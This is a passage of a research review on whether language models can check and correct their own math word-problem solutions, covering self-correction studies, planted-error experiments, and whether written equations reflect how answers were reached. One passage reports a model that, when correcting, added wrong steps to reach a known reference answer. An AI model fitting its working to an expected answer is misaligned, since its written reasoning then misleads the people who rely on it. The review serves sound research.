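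The method fails when both versions contain the same formalisation error. In another problem, Kaleb buys 14 boxes of chocolates with 6 pieces in each and gives away 5 boxes. GPT-3 wrote A·C − B in both notations, subtracting boxes from pieces, and got 79 instead of 54. This is the same error as in the baker problem, and testing with random values cannot expose it because the two versions always agree. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting produced the correct answer to this problem.

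MathPrompter solved 92.5% of problems in MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, compared with 78.7% for a single chain of thought. But it repeated the procedure about five times and took the most common result, so each problem needed around ten expressions. Imani and colleagues took their baselines from an earlier paper, and the only one that used a majority vote scored 89.0% with a different model. The gain could therefore come from the algebra, the repetition or the use of Python for the arithmetic.

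Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, compared GPT-3's numerical answers with its formulas on 150 problems from SVAMP, another set of simple word problems. With a chain of thought, GPT-3 got 68.9% of the numerical answers and 64.2% of the formulas right. When it solved the numerical and symbolic versions separately, the two answers agreed only 51.2% of the time.

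The low agreement rate of 51% is encouraging for error detection. If the two versions failed independently, both would be right on about 44% of problems, and if their failures overlapped as much as possible, on 64%. The observed rate is closer to what independent failures would give, although some disagreements must come from trouble extracting a formula from the model's text.

Gaur and Saunshi wanted the formula to explain the numerical answer, so they tried to increase agreement between the two. They showed GPT-3 its numerical solution before it wrote the formula, and if the two still disagreed, told it to copy the solution with letters in place of numbers. Agreement rose to 74% and formula accuracy to 71.7%. But a formula copied from a solution is much less useful as a check than one written separately.

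Comparing the two results still gave some information about errors when the model saw its solution but wasn't told to copy it. The formula agreed with 83.9% of right numerical answers and 29.7% of wrong ones, so disagreement detects errors with a specificity of about 84% and a recall of about 70%. If 69% of answers are right overall, an answer that agrees with the formula is right about 86% of the time, and one that disagrees is wrong about two times in three. Each comparison takes at least four model calls, two to solve the problem and two to extract the results. Gaur and Saunshi didn't compare the method with a majority vote.

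### Making the second route different

Repeating the same calculation gives weak evidence, because a model tends to repeat its errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models (2026)* measured this for rough numerical estimates. On its main data, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two answers from the same model and 0.6 between answers from different models. Switching models therefore helps, but the errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer.

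Another option is to change the structure of the formula. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on logical descriptions of what a program should do. In one task, a Qwen model wrote 30 descriptions. The most common wrong one appeared eight times and the correct one five times, so a vote would have picked the wrong one. The paper's method makes the model write each description in two languages designed to give formulas different structures, and accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two benchmarks, this increased the share of accepted descriptions that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best rival method.

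Dai and colleagues argue that changing only the vocabulary would achieve nothing, because the formulas keep the same shape and the model can repeat its mistake. It did so in the problem about Kaleb's chocolates, making the same mistake in algebra and Python. Renaming t and r in the baker problem wouldn't help either. A more useful second route would calculate the value of all the rolls and then subtract the value of those kept: t·r·p − k·p = 1224 − 105 = 1119. A model that had subtracted 35 from the revenue would then have to account for the price of those 35 rolls.

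## Why do models miss errors in their own work, and when does revising make things worse?

A second calculation takes extra model calls, sometimes dozens. Having the model reread its solution and fix any mistakes would take fewer. By 2023, several research groups had reported that this worked, but Huang, Chen and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of the best-known gains depended on an oracle, a program that compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revisions as soon as one was right.

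Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help. The model answered a problem, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
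| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

With the oracle, GPT-3.5 corrected about a third of its wrong answers. Without it, the model also changed right answers to wrong ones, and these changes outnumbered the corrections by about 16 out of 1,319 problems. The other models were tested on samples of 200 problems, so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 problems.

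The wording of the review prompt made a large difference. Llama-2 lost 18.5 points in one round with the instruction to "report any serious problems you find", but only 4 points with an instruction to verify the answer and explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that a review prompt is extra text that can bias the model away from the answer it would give to the question alone. A prompt to find the error in an equation may therefore lead a model to change a correct one.

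Nearly all studies of self-correction, including Huang and colleagues', use solutions written in ordinary text. The main exceptions are GPT-5's check of its own equations and the QuaSAR correction test, so most conclusions about a model rereading its equations have to be inferred from research on ordinary text.

### Fixing an error after someone else has found it

A model that revises badly may be poor at finding errors, poor at fixing them, or both. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately. The researchers collected step-by-step solutions to five kinds of task, including multistep arithmetic and word sorting, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT models were poor at finding these mistakes, although Google Research's *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* describes them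 as "simple and unambiguous".

When Tyen and colleagues told the model where the mistake was and had it continue from there, performance improved on all five tasks. A small classifier they trained on other tasks also found mistakes better than a prompted large model did. Finding the error was therefore the main obstacle, which is the best argument for a layout that makes errors easier to find.

### When revising lowers the score

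As the Thought-ICS figures showed, revision is more likely to do harm when most answers are already right. Separating flagging from fixing shows why. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first. The model flags a share *f* of its right answers as wrong (one minus its specificity) and spoils a share *b* of those. It flags a share *r* of its wrong answers (its recall) and fixes a share *c* of those. If it leaves all other answers alone, then

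new accuracy = a − a·f·b + (1 − a)·r·c

Here is what happens with some made-up but reasonable values: f = 0.1, b = 0.5, r = 0.6 and c = 0.5.

| | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled | 3.0 points | 4.75 points |
| Wrong answers fixed | 12.0 points | 1.5 points |
| New accuracy | 69% | about 92% |

With the same reviewing skill, revision raises a weak model's score by nine points and lowers a strong model's by about three. The gains and losses balance when a/(1 − a) = r·c/(f·b). With these values the right-hand side is 6, so revision lowers the score of any model that starts above about 86%.

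Better recall alone wouldn't solve this. If the model that starts at 95% accuracy flagged every wrong answer, it would still drop to about 93%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% would instead raise its accuracy to 96%, even with recall unchanged. A layout that only helps a strong model notice more errors could therefore still lower its score. Splitting the review into many small checks adds to this risk because it can raise the false-alarm rate, *f*.

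### The same error under a different name

One reason for low recall is that a model may never start checking for errors. A chat model's input labels each turn as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong solution in either the user's turn or the model's and let the model continue. The model explained the mistake when the user's message gave 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, but ended its turn without comment when the same answer appeared as its own.

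The "blind spot" is the proportion by which a model's success falls when the error appears in its own text:

blind spot = 1 − (success on its own errors / success on the user's errors)

It averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that weren't trained as reasoning models, which means they reached the right answer only about a third as often when the error was in their own turn. The table shows some results on GSM8K solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted errors.

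| Model | Right after a user's error | Right after its own error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (a reasoning model) | 88.9% | 91.6% | −3% |

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's success on its own errors from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" rarely appear in ordinary collections of example answers, but the typical reasoning example in two larger collections contains 30 to 170 of them.

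These results suggest two simple changes to a formalised prompt. The user could paste the finished solution into a new message, as if somebody else had written it, or the prompt could require the model to write "Wait" after the equation and then compare the equation with the problem. No published study has tested either change on equations. Every solution in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct equation.

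The effect may be much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui showed three small models their own errors as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Small models evidently miss most of their own mistakes, even when the mistakes appear to be someone else's. A missing trigger doesn't explain GPT-5's 200 approvals either, because its prompt included an instruction to check the equations.

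### Solutions that resemble the checker's own

A model may also approve a wrong solution because it would have solved the problem the same way. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge answers to nine kinds of task, including GSM8K. The answers came from the judging model itself, from other models in its family, or from models in other families.

The benefit of checking answers can be measured as "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. In a comparison of twelve models, pairs with more similar solutions accepted each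 other's wrong answers more often.

This is another reason to choose a checker from a different family. But if both models have to use the same layout, their solutions may become more alike, and it isn't clear whether that would also make them share more errors.

Verifier gain also shows that accuracy depends on what a model does after flagging an answer. In the earlier example, the model starts at 95% accuracy and flags 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It therefore accepts right answers on 85.5% of problems and wrong answers on 2%, so 97.7% of the answers it accepts are right. If it discards each flagged answer and solves the problem again from scratch until it accepts one, its accuracy could approach 97.7%, whereas revising the flagged answers lowered it to about 92%.

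That figure is optimistic because it assumes a new attempt at a flagged problem is as likely to succeed as an attempt at any other, and flagged problems are probably harder than average. But when Lu and colleagues tried the procedure on 144 pairs of solvers and checkers, with up to ten attempts per problem, the actual gains closely followed the predicted ones. After a failed check, it may therefore be better to have the model write a new formalised solution than edit the old one.

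### Naming the wrong line

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether models could locate errors that weren't their own. It used 1,002 wrong student solutions to GSM8K problems, with about six steps each. The model had to name the first wrong step, either with or without a correct reference solution. In a third condition, it first corrected the student's solution, keeping the student's method, and then compared the original with that version.

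| Checker | No reference | Reference solution | Student's solution, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

Llama-3.1-405B solves 96.8% of GSM8K problems, yet it couldn't find the first error in more than a third of the student solutions, even when given a correct solution. Random guessing would have scored 18.3% on this task. Across models, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could locate the student's error.

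Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving problems, did worse when it was given more help. When it rewrote a student's solution, it often kept the original mistake and added new wrong steps to reach the reference answer. A model that has the right answer may do the same to its own equations, changing later lines until they produce the expected number.

When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the mistake well after the step where it occurred. When a variable was missing or unnecessary, they tended to place the mistake slightly too early. For calculation errors, their guesses showed no tendency to be early or late.

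This is a problem for formalised solutions because the equation comes near the start. A model that misses an error in the equation may wrongly mark the later substitution or arithmetic as the mistake. Any method that keeps everything before the marked step, as Thought-ICS does, will then keep the faulty equation.

A fixed layout might still make solutions easier to compare. Srivatsa and colleagues found that the best predictor of success was how closely the reference matched the student's working up to the error. Two formalised solutions to the same problem would list their variables, equations and substitutions in the same order, so a model could compare them line by line. Nobody seems to have tested this, and different choices of variables could cancel some of the benefit.

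### Correcting errors without noticing them

Li's 2026 experiments on GSM8K tested whether models could detect, locate and correct errors in the same set of wrong solutions. For each model, the table shows the share of its wrong solutions that it recognised as wrong and the share that it corrected.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised | Corrected when told to check | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
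| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude recognised 15 of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 43. At least 28 of those corrections were to solutions in which it had seen no error when asked, presumably because it solved the problem again and got a different result. The accuracy formula assumes that a model changes only the answers it flags. For a model that also changes others, r·c should be replaced by the share of all wrong answers that it fixes.

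The hint was the model's own prediction of where the error was. This probably explains why hints hurt GPT-3.5 and Claude, while true locations helped the models that Tyen and colleagues tested. DeepSeek corrected eight solutions with a hint and five without. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not support Li's conclusion that hints hurt all three models. A formalised prompt that makes the model identify its faulty line before fixing it could do worse than one that has it solve the problem again.

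The most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" mistakes. By the models' own classification, 44% of DeepSeek's errors came from the setup or interpretation of the problem and 22% from calculation, compared with 25% and 62% for GPT-3.5. If this pattern holds more widely, a formalised layout would do little to expose most of the errors that remain in strong models. But with only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could be from 6% to 35%, and no human checked the classification.

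With up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its wrong solutions and Claude 61%. The procedure was tested only on wrong solutions, so these figures don't measure how often, if at all, it would make correct answers wrong.

### Do more elaborate methods work?

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods across a range of models and tasks. On about 100 GSM8K problems, models given a basic prompt with no correction solved an average of 86.5%. The table shows how other methods changed that score.

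| Method | Uses outside tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no correction | no | +5.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | no | +5.8 |
| Self-Refine | no | +5.3 |
| RCI | no | +0.5 |
| Reflexion | no | −18.8 |
| Reflexion with tools | yes | +3.4 |
| RARR | yes | +2.5 |
| RATT | yes | +1.6 |
| CRITIC | yes | −9.0 |

Six of the eight correction methods in Tie and colleagues' study improved on the basic prompt. The study reports an average loss of 1.4 points only because the other two had large losses.

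The comparison with a chain of thought is more useful. Only Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions about its own solution, did better than a chain of thought, and the 0.3-point difference is negligible with so few problems. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that some apparent gains from self-correction came from a weak first prompt and disappeared once they improved that prompt. A formalised prompt with a review step should therefore be compared with a good single prompt, or gains from the extra instructions may be attributed to the review.

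In CorrectBench's tests on AQuA, Chain-of-Verification fixed 36% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and spoiled 8% of its right ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below about 82%. Claude started at 81%, so the expected gain is close to zero. RARR, which looks up evidence before revising, fixed 49% and spoiled 4%, which raises the threshold to 92%.

### Training a model to check

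Except for part of Tsui's, these studies relied mainly on prompting, and critics of the pessimistic results can reply that most models never learned to check their work. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included mistakes and corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The model also improved on mathematical errors, although over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

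Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two ways of training a model with reinforcement learning. One rewarded the model for solving problems, and the other rewarded it only for correctly judging its own solutions. Half of those solutions were right and half were wrong, so the model couldn't do well by approving everything.

They then tested how accurately the models judged another model's solutions, and how many problems they solved on average over six benchmarks.

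| Model | Judging: untrained | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to check | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Models trained to check solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model trained to check needed only a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Training to solve barely improved the two smaller models' ability to judge solutions, but it helped the 7B model almost as much as training to check did. The advantage of training models to check may therefore shrink as models get larger, though Chen and colleagues tested none above 7B.

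The checking skill also carried over to unfinished work. When GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in partial solutions, the 7B model trained to check solutions reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the one trained to solve problems. This is close to the situation of a model that has just written a wrong equation and is about to use it.

Another approach is to train models to correct errors. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) does this with a method called SFS-DPO. The model is shown a solution that ends in a wrong step and is trained to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the step over one that builds on it. GSM8K scores rose by an average of 0.7 points across seven models. The paper also compares the method with two earlier ones on Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 86.2% before training.

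| Training method | Wrong steps flagged | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| LEMMA | 49.9% | 83.3% |
| S²R | 54.6% | 84.4% |
| SFS-DPO | 33.2% | 86.7% |
| SFS-DPO with explanations | 35.9% | 87.1% |

The two methods that flagged the most errors left the model less accurate than it was before training. False alarms could explain this, since a model that flags more wrong steps often flags more correct ones too.

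In the last version, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each mistake, and the model learned to explain the mistake before correcting it. This raised the average gain on GSM8K only from 0.7 to 0.9 points, or about two more problems in 1,319. It is one of the few direct measurements of what an explanation adds, although the explanations were of errors, not substitutions.

One example from the paper involves a formalisation error. A custodian has five eight-hour days to clean 80 classrooms, each taking 15 minutes, and the problem asks what percentage of the day goes to cleaning. Before the correction training, a Qwen2 model divided the total cleaning time by the length of a single day and got 250%. It wrote that a percentage can't exceed 100 in this case and that there must be a mistake, but then repeated the same calculation several times. After training, the model first identified the multiplication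 by 100 as the mistake, then used all 40 working hours and got the right answer, 50%.

The untrained model detected the error but could not locate it. A formalised layout might have helped by listing d = 5 days as a variable that the equation never used. An absurd result is a useful sign of an error, but most wrong equations give believable answers, such as 1,189 dollars for the baker.

*Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines a related habit, in which a model repeats the same reasoning after learning that its answer is wrong. The experimenters trained models on a rule-finding puzzle that rewards testing one's own guesses, then gave them up to five more attempts at competition problems they had failed. The paper reports that the models' training in testing guesses carried over to these problems, although the gains could easily have been due to chance in two comparisons where starting accuracy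 was higher.

### Models that check while they solve

Reasoning models already do much of this checking without a special prompt. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A further review added almost nothing for Qwen3 or the DeepSeek models. Tie and colleagues found that correction methods hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's scores. GPT-5 may have gained so little from rereading its finance equations because it also checks its work without being asked.

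*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gave several reasoning models the error-finding test from Tyen and colleagues and concluded that they have begun to recognise errors in reasoning. The old result that models can't find mistakes therefore shouldn't be applied to reasoning models without new evidence. However, the physics experiment by Yeadon and colleagues showed that they are far from reliable on hard material.

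Even when a reasoning model recovers from an error, it may not correct the error in its written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted mistakes in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on GSM8K problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the models gave the right final answer while the mistake stayed in the text. They explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6% of cases. If the same happens with formalised solutions, a solution could contain a wrong equation but end with the right answer, and a score based only on answers would count it as correct.

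## Do the written equations show how the model reached its answer?

Suppose a formalised solution to the baker problem has k = 35 in the variable list, 53 in the substitution line, and the correct answer, 1,119 dollars, at the end. A reader who compares the lines will find the error and probably conclude that the answer is wrong. But the model evidently didn't use the 53. Correcting that line wouldn't change the answer, and the solution doesn't show how the model got 1,119.

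A model's answer depends logically on a written equation if it follows from that equation and the others, which a reader can check by working through them. It depends causally on the equation if the model would have answered differently with a different equation, which only an experiment can show. Causal dependence matters to anyone who checks only some of the equations, or who corrects one and expects the answer to change.

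### Planting an error partway through a solution

In the usual experiment, researchers alter one step of a solution, delete everything after it and have the model continue. The model may follow the altered step to a wrong answer, point out the mistake and correct it, or continue with the right values without mentioning the mistake. In the last case, if the edit changes 5 + 3 = 8 apples to 5 + 7 = 12, the model might just write that there are 8 apples.

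Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took problems from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and kept only those the model had already solved correctly in at least three steps. On GSM8K they changed a number or an operator, and on the other two sets they inserted a false statement, such as a claim that the correct option was impossible. They later also changed numbers in three computational BBH tasks and four MMLU subjects. One of the BBH tasks was multistep arithmetic, which requires evaluating a long expression.

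The table shows what Gemma did next.

| Problems | Change | Followed the error | Corrected it in writing | Silently got the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | operator | 2.6% | 1.9% | 95.5% |
| GSM8K | number | 8.6% | 0.4% | 90.9% |
| Multistep arithmetic | number | 64.5% | 0.6% | 34.8% |
| Multistep arithmetic | false statement | 18.6% | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| All BBH tasks | false statement | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |
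| MMLU | false statement | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |

Gemma almost never corrected arithmetic in writing. On GSM8K it usually got the right answer anyway, and on multistep arithmetic it usually followed the altered number. Its written correction rate was also 0.0% on BBH's other two computational tasks, counting objects and evaluating true-or-false expressions.

Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies on its written steps more when the task is hard for it. The size of the planted error made little difference. Gemma followed 6% to 9% of the errors on GSM8K and 65% to 68% on multistep arithmetic, whether the error added 1 to a number or more than doubled it. They describe the rise between the two tasks as sixteenfold, but nearly four-fifths of their GSM8K edits changed an operator rather than a number. For number changes alone, the rate rose from 8.6% to 64.5%, which is still a large increase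 of about seven and a half times. Llama showed a similar rise, from about 12% to 78%.

A wrong line is therefore weak evidence of a wrong answer on easy word problems but much stronger evidence on harder arithmetic, where the model is unlikely to point out the error. Earlier errors were also more likely to be followed. Across all tasks, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors planted a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those planted three-quarters of the way through. A formalised solution has its equation near the start, so a mistake in it has more steps left to affect.

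### Counting silent recoveries

If a model reads an altered 7 and then calculates with the correct 3, it may have noticed the error and fixed it without comment, or it may never have used the altered line. The written output looks the same in both cases. Jia and Mu had Claude Haiku label the cases that a keyword search couldn't settle. Their instructions counted the use of a correct value as an "implicit correction", even if the model never mentioned the error. When they tried four versions of the instructions on all 15,336 recoveries, the share labelled as silent ranged from 4% to 89%.

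Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of them, and on all of them about whether the model had followed the error. They relabelled 86 of the 119 original corrections as silent recoveries, and only 13 silent recoveries as corrections. The original labels therefore overstate written correction, and the table's figures for MMLU and BBH are probably too high. On GSM8K, the annotators agreed with 98.6% of the original labels, which supports the near-zero rate there. A later GSM8K test with smaller changes to the numbers put written correction at 14% to 22%, but nobody checked those labels by hand, and the same instruction may have inflated them.

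The annotators also found that the scoring program had misread correct answers as wrong in 14 of 35 BBH cases. Those cases came from tasks whose answers are words or letters, so the multistep arithmetic result is probably unaffected.

This settles how to count silent recoveries, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model. The annotators applied a written definition that requires a correction to be visible in the text. That is the useful definition for someone checking a formalised solution, because a silent correction leaves the wrong line in place.

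### A more optimistic result

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama-3.1-405B then inserted an error, and the original model continued as if it had written all the text.

In one problem, Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 and got an overtime rate of 15 dollars. Continuing from there, Llama-3.3-70B pointed out that the problem gives 1.2 and recalculated the rate as 12 dollars. The model caught this substitution error without a variable list, which should expose errors of this kind.

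The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with and without a planted error.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
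| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Recovery rates were similar on GSM-Symbolic, which gives GSM8K problems new names and numbers, so the models probably weren't just recalling memorised answers.

Much of the apparent conflict with Jia and Mu comes from definitions. Silver and colleagues count any correct final answer as a recovery, whether or not the model mentions the error. They give examples of written corrections but didn't count them, so their results are compatible with a written correction rate near zero for most models.

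But on final answers alone, the two papers disagree in the opposite direction. Gemma-2-9B got the right answer after about 96% of planted errors on GSM8K in one experiment, while the larger Gemma 2 27B did so on only 12% of problems in the other. The most likely explanation is that the experiments used different kinds of error. Jia and Mu mostly changed operators, which may leave the step's correct result in place for later steps to use. A rule that changes a number may also change one that no later step needs. Silver and colleagues had a large model write the errors, which included misplaced decimal points and changes of meaning, such as "60% more than" for "60% of". Neither group tried the other's errors, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, small models rely heavily on their written steps when an error changes the facts of the problem, even on easy problems.

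After a planted error, Gemma 2 27B kept 13% of its normal score on GSM8K but 44% on the harder MATH-500. This also doesn't fit the idea that models rely more on their text when problems are harder. The drop may be smaller on MATH-500 because solutions to competition problems are longer, so the first 100 tokens contain less that matters.

QwQ, a reasoning model, solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when continuing its own altered text, but only 24.0% when continuing text that another model had started. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly fell with this change, and it solved 87.0% when continuing another model's text. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar style of writing. This is relevant to formalised prompts because they also impose a style, although the model still writes the text itself.

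### Steps that make no measurable difference

Other researchers have measured how much each step of a solution matters. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how far this changed the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a model can often work around one bad step if the rest are sound. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

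score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 93% in the first case and from 40% to 30% in the second, the score is ½(0.02 + 0.10) = 0.06.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On the competition problems in MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Intermediate calculations were the largest group of decorative steps, but they may also be the most common kind of step overall.

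The method probably scores early steps too low, because the model has to give its final answer immediately after the step being tested, without any further working. After only a variable list and an equation, it may have little chance of getting the answer right whether or not the equation is correct, so altering the equation would barely change its confidence. Later steps did tend to score higher.

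Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance without altering anything. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in a solution and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability when the step is added:

importance = P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without it)

With reasoning mode off, only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Solutions to GSM8K problems were less likely to contain such a step than solutions to harder competition problems.

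An answer can depend on a step that scores low on this measure. A capable model will write 17·24 = 408 for the baker problem almost every time, so supplying that step adds almost nothing to the chance of reaching 1,119. Replacing it with 17·24 = 398 could still change the answer. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a necessary step can have an importance of zero. The planted-error experiments are therefore more useful for error checking, because they test whether a wrong step changes the answer.

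Du and colleagues also tested whether the important steps can be recognised by reading them. They trained models to predict which steps had changed the outcome, then looked at the 0.5% of steps that each model rated highest. Of these steps, 55% to 72% were important in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 29% were in correct solutions. If trained models can't tell which lines of a correct solution mattered, a person reading the equations probably can't either.

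### Are equations used more than words?

A direct test would be to write the same step in symbols and in words, alter the same number in both, and compare how often the model followed the error. The literature lacks this experiment, but several results are relevant.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) came closest to answering this question in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* They deleted tokens from correct GSM8K solutions one at a time, each time choosing the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining text and the answer. In solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this procedure deleted tokens in explicit equations later than average and arithmetic expressed in words earlier.

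The deletion method favours equations, which weakens this result as evidence that models rely more on them. Deleting the 24 from "17 × 24 = 408" makes the 408 hard to predict, so the method tends to keep the 24 even if deleting it would not affect the final answer. When Singh and Hakkani-Tür considered only the probability of the answer, equations still lasted longer than average, but the gap between symbols and words narrowed. They also warn against treating the order of deletion as a causal explanation of how the model works.

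The multistep arithmetic results support the same conclusion. Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers and 18.6% of false statements. But the two kinds of edit differ in more than notation, because an abrupt claim about the answer is easier to ignore than a wrong number inside a calculation. On the object-counting and true-or-false tasks, Gemma followed false statements slightly more often than altered numbers.

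Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, could usually tell from the internal activity of Qwen and Gemma models whether a passage of written reasoning involved turning words into formulas, rearranging algebra or doing arithmetic. This shows that the models represent these operations differently, but not that their answers depend on them.

### Finding errors inside the model

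If the text is an unreliable guide, a program could look for errors in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's activations at the equals sign of sums such as 327 + 471, just before it wrote the result.

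The probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the first digit would be right, on a test set where guessing would score 50%. Other probes could usually recover the correct first digit even when the model was about to write a wrong one. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the right result. Even so, a wrong equation evidently leaves out some of what the model had computed.

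The next test used GSM8K problems that need only addition, with new three-digit numbers. Probes trained on plain sums detected errors with about 85% accuracy when the model had to write each step as an equation, while the best detector reached 72% when the model wrote freely. This is one of the few signs that an equation layout makes errors easier to detect, perhaps because the equals sign gives the probe a consistent position to read from. But the detectors for free text had different training data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

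Correcting the errors was much harder than detecting them. On 685 steps written as equations, the detector flagged 178 errors and 22 correct steps. After each flagged step, Sun and colleagues added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. The best wordings fixed 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%). A longer message, in which the model admitted an error and promised to add step by step, fixed only 11. Four of the five wordings left all 22 correct steps unchanged, and the fifth made one of them wrong.

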